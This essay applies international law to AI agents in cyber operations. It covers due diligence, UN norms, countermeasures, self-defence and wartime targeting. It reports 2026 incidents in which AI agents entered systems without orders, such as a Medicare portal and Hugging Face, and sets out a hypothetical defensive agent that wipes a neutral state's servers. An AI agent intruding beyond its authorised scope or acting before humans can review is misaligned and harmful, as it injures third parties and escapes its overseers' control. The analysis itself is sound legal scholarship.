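In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible in 1949, because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had done nothing to warn the ships. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It added that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge of what happens there.

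The Court reached this result without establishing who laid the mines or why. Due diligence is therefore a promising rule for intrusions where there may be no order to find, though it depends on what people in the territorial state's government knew.

The experts behind *Tallinn Manual 2.0* adapted the duty to cyber operations in Rule 6 and described in Rule 7 what a state must do to comply. Together the rules contain five elements, and a state breaches the duty only if all of them are present:

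1. The operation uses the state's territory, or cyber infrastructure that its government controls elsewhere.
2. The operation affects a right of the target state. Private hackers generally can't breach international law themselves, so the experts asked whether the operation would have been a breach if the territorial state had carried it out.
3. The target state suffers serious adverse consequences.
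4. The territorial state knows about the operation, or should know. Lawyers call the second possibility constructive knowledge.
5. The territorial state does not take the measures that are feasible in the circumstances to end the operation.

Some governments have given more detail in positions collected on the CCDCOE's *Due diligence* page. Norway would find constructive knowledge where a state would have learned of the operation in the normal course of events. Norway considers this more likely if the intruder used well-known, easily detected malware. An agent that writes new code for each target leaves less for a government to recognise, so its victims will find constructive knowledge harder to prove.

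Denmark does not count inconvenience or minor disruption as sufficient harm. The Czech Republic accepts serious non-physical harm, such as consequences for hospitals. Governments broadly agree that a state must make a proper effort but need not succeed, and that a state with greater technical capacity must do more. Austria thinks a state must at least inform the victim. Italy says a state should share what it knows, but finds no general obligation to do so.

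The Tallinn experts rejected a general duty of prevention, and several governments add that states need not monitor every network on their territory. Ireland goes somewhat further and would require a state to take reasonable steps to prevent a harmful operation if it is aware of an identifiable risk that someone within its jurisdiction intends one. A company testing an agent on public spending data has no such intention, though Ireland offers the case of intended harm only as an example of when prevention is due.

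### Which governments accept the duty as binding

Governments that treat due diligence as binding in cyberspace include Costa Rica, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The African Union takes the same position. The CCDCOE also lists Australia, but the Australian text is weaker: a state that is aware of an internationally wrongful act from its territory, and able to end it, "should take reasonable steps to do so".

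Britain and Israel regard due diligence as a voluntary norm for now. New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that a binding duty exists, and says that any such duty should apply only when a state has actual knowledge of the activity. Canada describes what it expects of states but is still studying whether the law requires it.

In 2021, the United States said it had not found enough state practice, or enough evidence that states believe themselves bound, to support a general obligation. But in the same paragraph it said it believes that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It is unclear from the text whether this "must" expresses a legal duty.

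Israel's reason for caution about due diligence applies poorly to AI companies. Due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a government typically supervises the activity, such as a polluting power plant. Israel argues that cyberspace is different because it is mostly private and decentralised. That is true of a hacker with a laptop, but a company that trains frontier models in large data centres is more like the power plant, since its government knows where it is and can regulate it. Israel's objection is stronger for privately run copies of open-weight models.

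### The UN norms, and whether they need a human author

The UN cyber norms contain a version of the same duty. Norm 13(c), one of eleven in the 2015 experts' report, asks states not to tolerate internationally wrongful acts that they know others are committing from their territory with information technology. The norm does not require a human to have chosen the victim, but read literally it does require a wrongful act, which normally only a state can commit. If a company's agent strays into a foreign server, there may be no such act for the host government to stop. The Tallinn Manual closes this gap by asking whether the operation would have been wrongful if a state had conducted it.

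Two norms concern critical infrastructure. The first asks states not to conduct or knowingly support operations that breach their legal obligations and intentionally damage it or impair its services. A person must have intended the damage for this norm to be broken. If an intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy a power company's files and the agent shuts down a substation by mistake, the service can say that it kept to the norm. The second asks states to protect their own infrastructure, and applies equally to intrusions by people and by AI agents.

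Under another norm, a state should respond when a country whose critical infrastructure is under malicious attack asks for help, or asks the state to stop activity coming from its territory. "Malicious" suggests a person with a bad motive, but a government can have a server disconnected without knowing the motive, so an agent acting alone is little obstacle to applying the norm. Delay is a bigger obstacle, because the victim has to notice the intrusion before it can ask, and Australia heard about the Medicare breach 84 days afterwards. A portal for health statistics also may not count as critical infrastructure, in which case the norm would not apply.

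Under the supply chain norm, states should take reasonable steps so that users can trust the products they buy. A government could do this by requiring developers to test agents before release, whether or not anyone intended harm. States should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions. This is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which is not a malicious tool and may pick up an unwanted behaviour in training that no one deliberately hid.

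The last relevant norm encourages responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities. It applies whether or not a human was behind the operation, and it is roughly what OpenAI did on 10 September when it emailed a public inbox for security flaws. The email disclosed that an OpenAI model had used the flaw, but according to Information Age, the agency's head of information security first alerted colleagues to "a potential vulnerability". Technicians can handle a flaw in a portal, but an intrusion by a foreign company's agent also concerns ministers and diplomats. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later found, in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for identifying an incident like this one.

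### The claim against the United States

Nobody in the US government ordered the Medicare breach, so due diligence is the most obvious basis for an Australian claim against the United States. On the known facts, the claim fails for more than one reason.

The territorial element is probably met, because OpenAI is an American company and the United States has authority over it. But if Australia relied strictly on territory, it would have to establish where the agent ran, and the published accounts do not identify the data centre.

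Whether the breach affected an Australian right depends on the dispute over sovereignty. If the US government had entered the portal itself, France and the African Union would call that a violation. Governments that require harmful effects probably would not, since the agent only read files and left one small test file. Australia's position on due diligence is another difficulty, because it refers to an "internationally wrongful act" and a private company's break-in is not normally one.

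The harm is too small to count as serious, since nobody has found that the agent reached personal information or deleted anything. PM&C itself was less concerned about the direct damage than about the gaps in government readiness that the incident exposed. Australia could include the cost of the investigation and repairs, but it would struggle to argue that this makes the harm serious.

Knowledge is the other element that is clearly not met. Even OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security on how one of the best-resourced AI companies could not see its own agent at work in real time. A government without access to OpenAI's records could hardly have noticed the breach sooner.

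Australia could argue that the United States should have known of the danger in general. That would have been difficult in June, because none of the similar intrusions now known were public yet. It became easier in July, when the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's incidents were disclosed. Researchers found signs that OpenAI agents were still trying to hack websites in mid-September, and a victim of one of those attempts would have a stronger argument than Australia that the United States should have been watching. Austria's position would help such a victim, because Austria measures diligence by what an average "good government" would do and accepts that new technology can raise the standard. But general awareness that agents sometimes stray still falls short of knowledge of a particular operation.

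The remaining question is whether the United States could have taken feasible measures. Rule 7 requires a state to put an end to an operation, and this one was over before anyone knew about it. Agents will often cause this problem, because they can finish an intrusion overnight, before a government can respond. At least on Austria's view, the United States might have owed Australia a prompt warning if it had learned of the breach in August. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI told the US government before it told Australia.

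Costa Rica recognises a second duty that avoids some of these difficulties. It would require states to take appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, including non-physical harm, even if the activity that causes it is lawful. A claimant relying on this duty would not have to show that the agent's entry breached a right, and could point to how the United States regulated AI testing beforehand. The claimant would still have to show significant harm, so the Medicare claim would still fail.

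### If the government had been warned, or a hospital had been damaged

Suppose Germany had discovered in May that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website, and had sent the US government the logs with a warning that the same agents were trying other public sites. Suppose the United States had then done nothing, and in June an agent had entered the Medicare portal. The United States would have had knowledge of the activity, provided the warning was specific enough to identify it. It would also have had feasible measures available. Officials could have telephoned OpenAI and asked it to cut its test agents off from the live internet, as the company later did. The US government has stronger powers too. Csernatoni and Pawlak reported in July that a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models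 for every customer.

Under the Tallinn rules, Australia's claim would still fail for lack of serious harm. Australia would do better to quote the United States' own published position, which requires reasonable steps after notification of "harmful activity" and does not mention serious consequences. That test might be easier to meet on this point, even though the United States denies the general duty. The United States could answer that it meant notice from the victim, or that it was describing good policy rather than a legal duty.

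Now suppose there was no warning, but the agent entered a hospital network in Sydney and disabled it for three days, forcing surgeons to cancel operations. The harm is serious under any of the published tests. Most governments that accept sovereignty as a rule would probably agree that the United States would have violated it if it had done this itself. Britain would disagree, since it recognises no such rule and the agent coerced nobody. But the United States still did not know what the agent was doing, and serious harm does not prove that it knew. If Australia traces the agent on the first morning and tells Washington, the duty starts then, and the United States could breach it by leaving the agent running for the other two days.

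| Element | Medicare breach | US government warned first | Hospital disabled, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| Right of Australia | Disputed | Disputed | Met, for most states that treat sovereignty as a rule |
| Serious consequences | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Knowledge | Not met | Met, if the warning was specific | Not met until the United States learns of it |
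| Failure to take feasible measures | No chance to act in time | Met, if officials did nothing | Depends on the response after that |

Australia would have its strongest case if American officials knew about the operation and did nothing. The absence of a human order would then hardly matter, because Australia's complaint would be about the officials' failure to act.

### A model, a server, an operator and a target in four states

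A single operation may involve several territories. Suppose a company in State A provides a model that runs on rented servers in State B, and a criminal in State C uses it to attack a port in State D.

State B most clearly has a duty, because the operation physically runs there. In Norway's view, the duty applies whether the person behind an operation is in the territory or uses its infrastructure from abroad. State C also has a duty, since the Dutch position covers both people and networks in a state's territory. The African Union would extend the duty to any state that the traffic merely passes through, if that state knows about it and can do something about it.

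State A's duty is the hardest to determine. Creating a model in a state does not make that state the territory from which every user operates. But if the company still hosts the model, it can close the criminal's account, and State A can tell it to. Ireland's wording extends to operations by "persons within its jurisdiction", and the African Union's to territory under a state's jurisdiction or control. Neither clearly covers a company whose foreign customer misuses its product, though Ireland's comes closer. If the company published the weights and the criminal runs a private copy, State A cannot shut that copy down and can offer little beyond advice.

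State D can notify all three states, because each answers for its own failure to act. It can ask A to have the account closed, B to disconnect the server, and C to arrest the criminal. The owner of the data centre in B may see only a customer using a lot of computing power, so B will probably know nothing about the intrusion until D writes. In an intrusion that nobody ordered, there is no criminal in C, and the company that runs the agent is the one to contact.

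If Anthropic is right about GTG-1002, Chinese operators used an American company's model against organisations in several countries. To the extent that Claude ran on American servers, the espionage ran from US territory, and on the African Union's view the United States would have owed the other victims whatever action was feasible once it knew. Anthropic probably did most of what that duty would have required when it banned the accounts.

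### What the UN's permanent mechanism has said about AI

Governments could settle some of these questions in the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on digital security. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July. It takes all decisions by consensus, as its chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, reminded delegates at the opening meeting (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026, unofficial transcript).

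The UN working group's final report in 2025 noted that AI had made malicious operations easier to carry out and said that states should ensure the security of AI systems. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize AI threats, while the United States and Israel opposed detailed work on them as outside the mandate of both the group and its successor.

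AI came up repeatedly when states discussed threats in July, and a few delegates addressed autonomy directly. In the transcript of the third meeting, also published in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the Netherlands warned that agentic AI was accelerating existing threats, and Greece mentioned "autonomous cyber tools". Canada said frontier models could find vulnerabilities autonomously and orchestrate multi-stage operations. But France thought AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks without yet fundamentally changing their nature, and it worried about a divide between countries with access to frontier models and those without.

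The delegates who raised AI mostly described malicious people using it. Australia's delegation spoke of propaganda, phishing and help with planning physical strikes. The Australian government did not yet know about the previous month's Medicare breach.

States differed over what the mechanism should do about AI. France wanted its thematic groups to examine how the existing framework, especially the voluntary norms, applies to AI. New Zealand wanted the mechanism to keep to AI's implications for cybersecurity and leave AI governance to other UN bodies. Israel also warned against duplication and asked for a technologically neutral approach. In its statement on threats, the United States did not mention AI, rejected new binding agreements, and called for carrying out the eleven norms instead of "searching for gaps that do not exist".

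Russia wants binding agreements, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Russia's delegate also asked the mechanism to discuss technology companies, including AI developers, that work for intelligence agencies and armed forces. Iran raised the responsibilities of private companies whose activities have effects abroad. This is close to the Australian case, though Iran was mainly complaining about digital platforms and American and Israeli operations against it.

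Malawi reaffirmed the norm on territory in general terms. France accused Russia of violating the UN framework by using, or actively tolerating, hostile cyber groups on Russian soil. The norm best fits the kind of situation France alleges, in which a government knows about such groups and chooses to leave them alone.

The mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026 and could discuss an incident like the Medicare breach in detail. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that states were still arguing in July over how to appoint the people who would run the groups, and that the consensus rule gives every state a veto in practice. The United States, where most of the companies involved in the 2026 intrusions are based, could therefore block agreement on any reading of the norms that would require it to supervise those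 companies' agents more closely.

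## Use of force, countermeasures and self-defence at machine speed

If a state does nothing about a harmful operation run from its territory, or there is no time to ask it to act, the victim state has to decide what it may do on its own. Governments usually spend days or weeks on that decision. A defensive agent could trace an intrusion and strike back within minutes, which leaves very little time to meet the conditions international law sets.

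### Four kinds of response

The mildest response is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* gives visa restrictions and the recall of an ambassador as examples. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran in 2022 after a cyber operation against Albanian government systems. The other three responses can excuse acts that would normally be unlawful, so they have stricter conditions.

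| Response | What triggers it | Must a state be behind the operation? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Any unfriendly act | No | The response must itself be lawful |
| Countermeasures (Tallinn Rules 20 to 25) | A breach of international law | Yes, and only that state may be the target | No force; proportionate, temporary and reversible as far as possible; normally a demand first |
| Necessity (Rule 26) | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No | The only way to protect the interest; no serious harm to another state's essential interests |
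| Self-defence (Rule 71) | An armed attack or, for many states, an imminent one | Disputed | Necessary and proportionate |

Marta Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, concludes that retorsion is the only self-help measure that software can safely carry out on its own. It can block a foreign state's traffic, slow it down or lure intruders to a decoy without having to identify who is responsible. Stroppa also suggests that a program could enter the adversary's network and then wait for people to decide what to do. That is riskier, because France and the African Union treat unauthorised entry as a breach of sovereignty, and such a breach can't count as retorsion, which must be lawful.

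### When a cyber operation counts as force

Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The Tallinn experts listed eight factors that states are likely to consider. The most important is severity, and others include how soon the consequences appear, how directly they follow from the operation and how far the operation intrudes into the target's systems.

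None of these factors depends on whether a person or a program chose the individual steps. Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, and lawyers generally regard that as force. Haataja would say the same of the hypothetical "AI Stuxnet". Speed doesn't turn an operation into force either, so an agent that copies a million files in a minute has not used force. An agent that floods a town has used force, even if it first spent six months learning to control the dam.

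Self-defence requires an armed attack, which most states understand as the gravest form of force. New Zealand's example is an operation that disables the cooling of a nuclear reactor and causes serious damage and loss of life. The United States, however, holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right to self-defence. According to Stroppa, states including Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain look for injury, death or physical damage, while France, Norway and Singapore accept that severe disruption of critical infrastructure might be enough even without physical harm. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly classed a cyber operation as an armed attack.

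For states that distinguish between force and armed attack, a victim can suffer unlawful force and still not be allowed to respond with force. Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility also excludes force as a countermeasure, though a minority of the Tallinn experts would have allowed some forcible countermeasures.

A defensive agent is poorly placed to determine which side of these lines an operation falls on. It can detect that a water company's pumps have stopped, but may be unable to determine whether a hospital has lost its water supply. Haataja points out that the agent's developers would have to code a threshold of harm in advance, although governments treat the decision as partly political.

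### What countermeasures demand of an agent

**Attribution.** The victim may take countermeasures only against the state that committed the breach, so it must identify that state first. Software can trace an attack to a machine, but seldom to a government. Finland has observed that a victim would normally take countermeasures during an operation but may be able to attribute it only afterwards. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, sympathises with this concern but considers prior attribution indispensable. In 2018 the UK said that a victim must be confident in its attribution before it acts. The Czech Republic allows urgent countermeasures without notice, but only if the victim can attribute the operation, because attackers can disguise its origin.

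Under Article 52, the victim must call on the responsible state to comply with its obligations, then notify it of the planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it can skip the notice and the offer. Austria accepts this exception and thinks it may be particularly relevant to cyber countermeasures. The UK thinks even the initial call is not always compulsory, for instance when the countermeasure depends on secrecy. Stroppa thinks the call is still required in an emergency.

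Governments have therefore relaxed the condition that software could most easily meet, since an agent can email a demand to a foreign ministry in a second. But the demand serves little purpose if the agent strikes a minute later, because the ministry has no time to answer. In the CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, an imaginary case for training lawyers, a victim state asks another state to shut down hostile servers and waits several days before protesting that nobody has replied.

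**Proportionality.** A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. In the 1978 *Air Service* arbitration between the United States and France, the tribunal accepted that this judgement can at best be approximate. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, cites this to argue that victims deserve some leeway if they have taken precautions. They should map a likely adversary's network in advance, use a second system to monitor the agent, help to repair unintended damage, and regularly review the agent's performance. Margulies admits that the law seems to be heading towards a general duty to take such precautions outside armed conflict, but that this is not yet settled law.

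Margulies also has the best answer to the lack of time, which is to do some of the assessment before an attack. If tests have already shown that a power grid's firewalls cannot stop a certain kind of attack, nobody has to establish this again during one. But this does little for attribution, because earlier tests can't show who will carry out a later attack.

**Reversibility.** A state with several effective countermeasures available should choose one that lets it resume its obligations later. An agent could be given a fairly simple instruction to suspend a server and never wipe it. The International Law Commission warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and countermeasures may not be punitive. The state must also end the measure once the other side complies, so someone has to be able to recall the agent.

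**Third states.** A countermeasure excuses the victim state only for breaching obligations it owes to the responsible state, not for breaching obligations to a third state. The third state can't complain merely because its companies lose some business, and Dias accepts that some effects may be too remote or unforeseeable to count as a breach. Neither point covers an agent that deliberately enters a server in a third state, because the entry is not a side effect.

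A country without such agents might want an ally to respond for it. François Delerue counts only six states that unequivocally support some form of countermeasures by uninjured states: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Dias finds too little evidence so far that such a right exists, but thinks an ally may help the victim take its own countermeasures if the help is otherwise lawful.

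### A mistaken response in six minutes

Suppose State A's cyber command has an agent defending the national electricity grid, with standing permission to disable the source of an attack.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | An intruder starts switching off substations in State A. |
| 02:02 | The agent blocks the intruder's connections, but the intruder returns through others. |
| 02:04 | The agent traces the commands to four servers of a government port authority in State B, a neutral country, and classes State B as the attacker. |
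| 02:05 | The agent enters the servers and wipes them. The commands stop. |
| 02:06 | The port's scheduling system, which ran on the same servers, fails. Ships can't unload for two days. |
| 02:25 | A duty officer in State A reads the first alert. |
| Nine days later | Investigators find that State C's intelligence service had hijacked the servers. |

As with the defensive agent in the haulage company's server, the wiping is State A's conduct and, except on the British view, probably violates State B's sovereignty unless State A has an excuse.

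**Countermeasures.** State A can't justify wiping the servers as a countermeasure because State B had done nothing wrong. State C's wrongdoing can't excuse a breach of State A's obligations to State B. State A might argue that State B neglected its duty of due diligence, but State B did not know about the attack and had only four minutes to find out. If State A had warned State B and State B had knowingly left the servers running, State B might have been a proper target. Even then, State A would have to explain why the agent wiped the servers if suspending them would have stopped the attack. On the actual facts, State A owes State B reparation, including for the port's provable losses.

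**Necessity** is State A's best argument because it doesn't depend on who the attacker was, so State A can still plead it despite its mistake about State B's role. State A must show that the attack put an essential interest in grave and imminent peril, and a national grid clearly qualifies as such an interest. The peril must have been real, because Article 25 does not cover one that the agent merely thought possible.

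State A must also show that it had no other way to protect the grid. If engineers could have disconnected the substations from the network and run them by hand, the argument fails. It also fails if the response seriously harmed an essential interest of State B. Losing a port for two days might cause such harm to an island that imports its food, but only inconvenience a large country. The agent had no information that the port's system was there, so it could not have taken this harm into account. State A also cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, for example by leaving a flaw open that it had known about for months.

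Even if State A meets all of these conditions, Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate State B for material loss. France also regards invoking necessity as a political decision that it must make case by case. A standing permission for an agent is hard to reconcile with this position unless ministers have approved it for a very narrow class of emergencies.

**Self-defence.** If the attack only cut the power for a while, most governments would probably not call it an armed attack, and State A could not claim self-defence. If it destroyed transformers and patients died, it was an armed attack, but State C carried it out, so State A would have to justify acting in State B. Most of the Tallinn experts would allow this if State B were unable or unwilling to stop the attack. A minority would require State B's consent or the Security Council's authorisation. State B had no chance to show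 what it was able or willing to do, so State A would have to prove that people would have died while it waited for an answer. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice treated the necessity of self-defence as a strict and objective requirement that leaves states no discretion. This conflicts with Margulies's proposal to give victims such discretion in self-defence.

### Whether a reasonable mistake should count

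The International Law Commission says that a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment "does so at its own risk", however sincere it was. Dias reports suggestions that good faith could be a mitigating factor, but this would reduce the consequences of a breach without excusing it.

Some lawyers would excuse a state that reasonably but mistakenly believed it was responding to a breach. They can cite *Air Service*, where the tribunal said that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". The Commission rejects that reading, noting that France had breached the agreement, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a mistaken belief would have been enough. Some national positions nevertheless refer to reasonable grounds to believe that the accused state was responsible. It is unclear whether this is meant to excuse a mistake or only to set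 the minimum evidence a state needs before it acts.

The argument for excusing a mistaken response is that cyberattacks are easy to disguise, and a victim who must be certain may never be able to respond in time. Schmitt's objection to excusing mistakes about sovereignty applies here too, because State B's port would be closed and it would have no claim against State A.

Agents strengthen the objection. In the example, no official believed anything about State B at 02:04, because no official knew about the problem. A test of reasonable belief would have to apply to the people who approved the agent months earlier. They could reasonably have believed that it was usually right, but they must also have known that attackers hijack servers in neutral countries.

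### Whether agents could start a war by mistake

Escalation could begin when an agent misreads an intrusion and disables systems in the wrong country. That country's own agents might treat this as an attack and respond, and the exchange could grow before any leader knows about it. Haataja warns that conflict could escalate "at machine speed" if states build automatic systems for hitting back.

People who fear this often compare it to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive down American share prices, most of which recovered within the hour. A five-second pause in trading on a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall, but rival armed forces have no comparable institution that could pause both sides' systems.

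No publicly documented case shows two states' agents fighting each other in this way. The 2026 intrusions did show that agents can enter systems nobody told them to enter, which is the first step in this sequence. The Australian government responded to one of these intrusions with a telephone call, a press conference and a parliamentary inquiry.

The evidence from simulations is mixed. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries, and all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now long out of date, and they were acting as national leaders, not defending a network. Human players have been more restrained. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider analysed war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found that players tended not to retaliate for cyberattacks.

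Real governments have mostly behaved the same way. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States reportedly used a cyber operation instead. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in a 2019 article, which Dias cites, that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating a conflict, partly because gaining access to a target takes long preparation, so a state may not have access to a suitable one when it wants to retaliate.

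That reason is weaker now, since agents can get into some networks in hours. The record of restraint also comes from a time when people made almost every decision about whether to respond. Although it is good evidence of how leaders react to cyberattacks, it is a poor guide to what automated defences would do before leaders hear of an attack.

Lennart Maschmeyer of the Georgia Institute of Technology expects AI to make cyber conflict more stable in the long run. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer argues that AI is better at detecting patterns, which defenders need, than at the deception and creativity that the most ambitious attacks need. The evidence includes the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions within four days and acted so conspicuously that Hugging Face's AI tools detected them. But Australia did not notice the Medicare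 breach until OpenAI reported it. Maschmeyer expects the largest organisations to benefit most from automated defence, which leaves many weaker targets in the meantime.

Maschmeyer also sees a danger in better defences. Attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. If they expect defenders to learn their methods quickly, they may put all their effort into one massive attack, which carries the greatest risk of losing control.

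A war started entirely by machines still seems unlikely, because a network defence agent can't normally launch a missile. A person has to order that, and past leaders have usually chosen not to. The more plausible danger is that agents do serious damage in the first few minutes of a crisis, and leaders who already expect an attack interpret the damage as the start of one. A government could reduce that danger by letting its agents act freely inside its own networks and requiring a person to approve any action outside them. In the example, this rule would probably have protected the port in State B, but it would also have let the intruder keep switching off substations until the duty officer read the alert at 02:25.

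## AI agents in cyber operations during armed conflict

When states are at war, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), applies alongside the rules on force and sovereignty. It lets each side attack the other's armed forces and limits the harm either side may do to civilians, regardless of who started the war.

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies between states once they use armed force against each other. Within a state, it applies when the government fights an organised armed group, or such groups fight each other, and the violence is intense enough. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, explains that IHL covers cyber operations conducted in the context of an armed conflict and associated with it. Governments have not settled when a cyber operation could start an armed conflict by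 itself, and Jeff Biller, writing for the Lieber Institute, found no real progress on this in 2025.

The Medicare breach and GTG-1002 therefore fall outside this law. GTG-20006 probably falls within it, if Anthropic is right to link the group to Russian espionage, because its operators pursued Ukrainian targets and military drones during Russia's war against Ukraine.

### What counts as an attack

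The most important targeting rules apply only to attacks. Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attack is any act of violence against the adversary, and violence used in defence counts as much as violence used in offence. An AI agent that destroys an intruder's server can therefore be carrying out an attack even when it is defending a network. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the core targeting rules bind it as customary law.

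Under Rule 92 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The manual's experts disagreed about whether disabling a machine without breaking it counts as damage. Most thought it does only if restoring the machine requires replacing physical components, while a minority thought disabling it was enough.

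Governments also disagree about what counts as an attack. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) found 24 states that mention attacks in their national positions. Six of these broadly require physical harm, twelve take a wider view and six leave the matter open. Israel, which is in the first group, would count cutting power to a military airfield as an attack if this could be expected to make an aircraft crash. Costa Rica counts disabling a computer as damage even if the effect is temporary and reversible, according to the NATO CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* page.

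The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual has its own test for when a cyber operation is an attack. Major Emily Bobenrieth, who reports on an expert panel in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), understands it to borrow from the law on resorting to war, so that an operation is an attack if its effects would count as a use of force had physical means caused them. The borrowed standard fits awkwardly, because a single rifle shot is an attack in wartime, while lawyers usually discuss the use of force in terms of larger events. The article *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* calls for a clearer and more current American position.

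In *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Rain Liivoja arranges the main views from narrowest to broadest. The table applies them to an agent inside a satellite internet company's network. Each test also covers everything covered by the narrower tests to its left.

| What the agent does | Physical harm | Replacement of components | Loss of function | Corruption of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
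| Copies messages | No | No | No | No |
| Deletes customer records while the service continues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Blocks terminals for six hours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Erases modems so that the company must replace them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a generator catch fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The replacement test can be hard to apply. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, malware wiped modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which served both Ukrainian forces and civilians across Europe. Viasat said the modems were not permanently unusable, yet it shipped tens of thousands of replacements. Whether the attack meets the test may depend on whether Viasat had to replace the modems or did so only because it was quicker.

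Ukraine's defence ministry uses the replacement test in an internal paper. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026) that the 2023 operation against the phone company Kyivstar can plausibly count as an attack. The operation cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled air-raid alert relays. Those effects don't show that anyone had to replace hardware, so the loss-of-function test would support Zavorotko's conclusion better than the ministry's replacement test.

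### Whether data is an object

If data is an object, deleting it can be an attack, and neither side may deliberately attack civilian data. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 states that had published a view on this. Israel and Denmark say that data is not an object, seven states treat it as one, and two are undecided. Israel argues that an object must be visible and tangible. Israel and Denmark would still count an operation against data as an attack if it foreseeably harmed people or physical things, as deleting blood types from hospital records might.

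The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, unprotected would defeat the purpose of international humanitarian law. Israel's view that data is not an "object" is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but the ICRC has the better argument about consequences, since a country can lose its land registry even if none of its servers are damaged.

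"Essential" is a difficult standard for an agent to apply. Participants in the November 2025 workshop that the Lieber Institute reported on objected that the standard is impractical and that it is hard to tell when data stops being essential. An agent would have to decide whether each database it found was essential, perhaps from little more than the file names.

### Operations below the threshold

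Scanning a network and copying its files are not attacks under any of these tests, so the main targeting rules would not cover most of what states are known to have used agents for, even in wartime. Under the narrower tests, an agent could also lock a country's pension system without anyone having to weigh the harm to pensioners. Biller expects governments to use more operations like this, which target civilian data and services but avoid clear physical damage.

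Article 57(1) of the Protocol still requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and medical services and relief organisations still have special protection. An older rule also forbids states from destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war demand it.

Article 48 requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives, but it is unclear whether this covers operations that fall short of an attack. Biggio and Kastelic say in their general account that it does, but they treat their example of malware that deletes data without physical damage as exempt on the narrow view.

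A state could also try to escape the targeting rules by arguing that it did not expect harm. If it sends an agent only to copy files and the agent unexpectedly disables a ventilator, the operation may not count as an attack under Rule 92. The intrusions that agents carried out without orders in 2026 weaken both this argument and the claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### An agent in a satellite network

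Suppose State A is at war with State B. State B's army has 400 terminals on a commercial satellite network. The network also serves 60,000 civilian customers, including hospitals and wind farms, and relays air-raid warnings. State A's commander wants to cut the army off from the network for six hours before an offensive and sends an AI agent to find its own way in. The agent could enter through the billing system and reach the server that manages the modems. From there it could block the army's terminals individually, erase every modem in the region or shut down the ground station.

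**What the commander must know at launch.** The principle of distinction requires State A to attack only military objectives. These are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. The army's terminals qualify, and the management server probably does too because the army's connection depends on it. A hospital's modem does not become a military objective just because it is on the same network.

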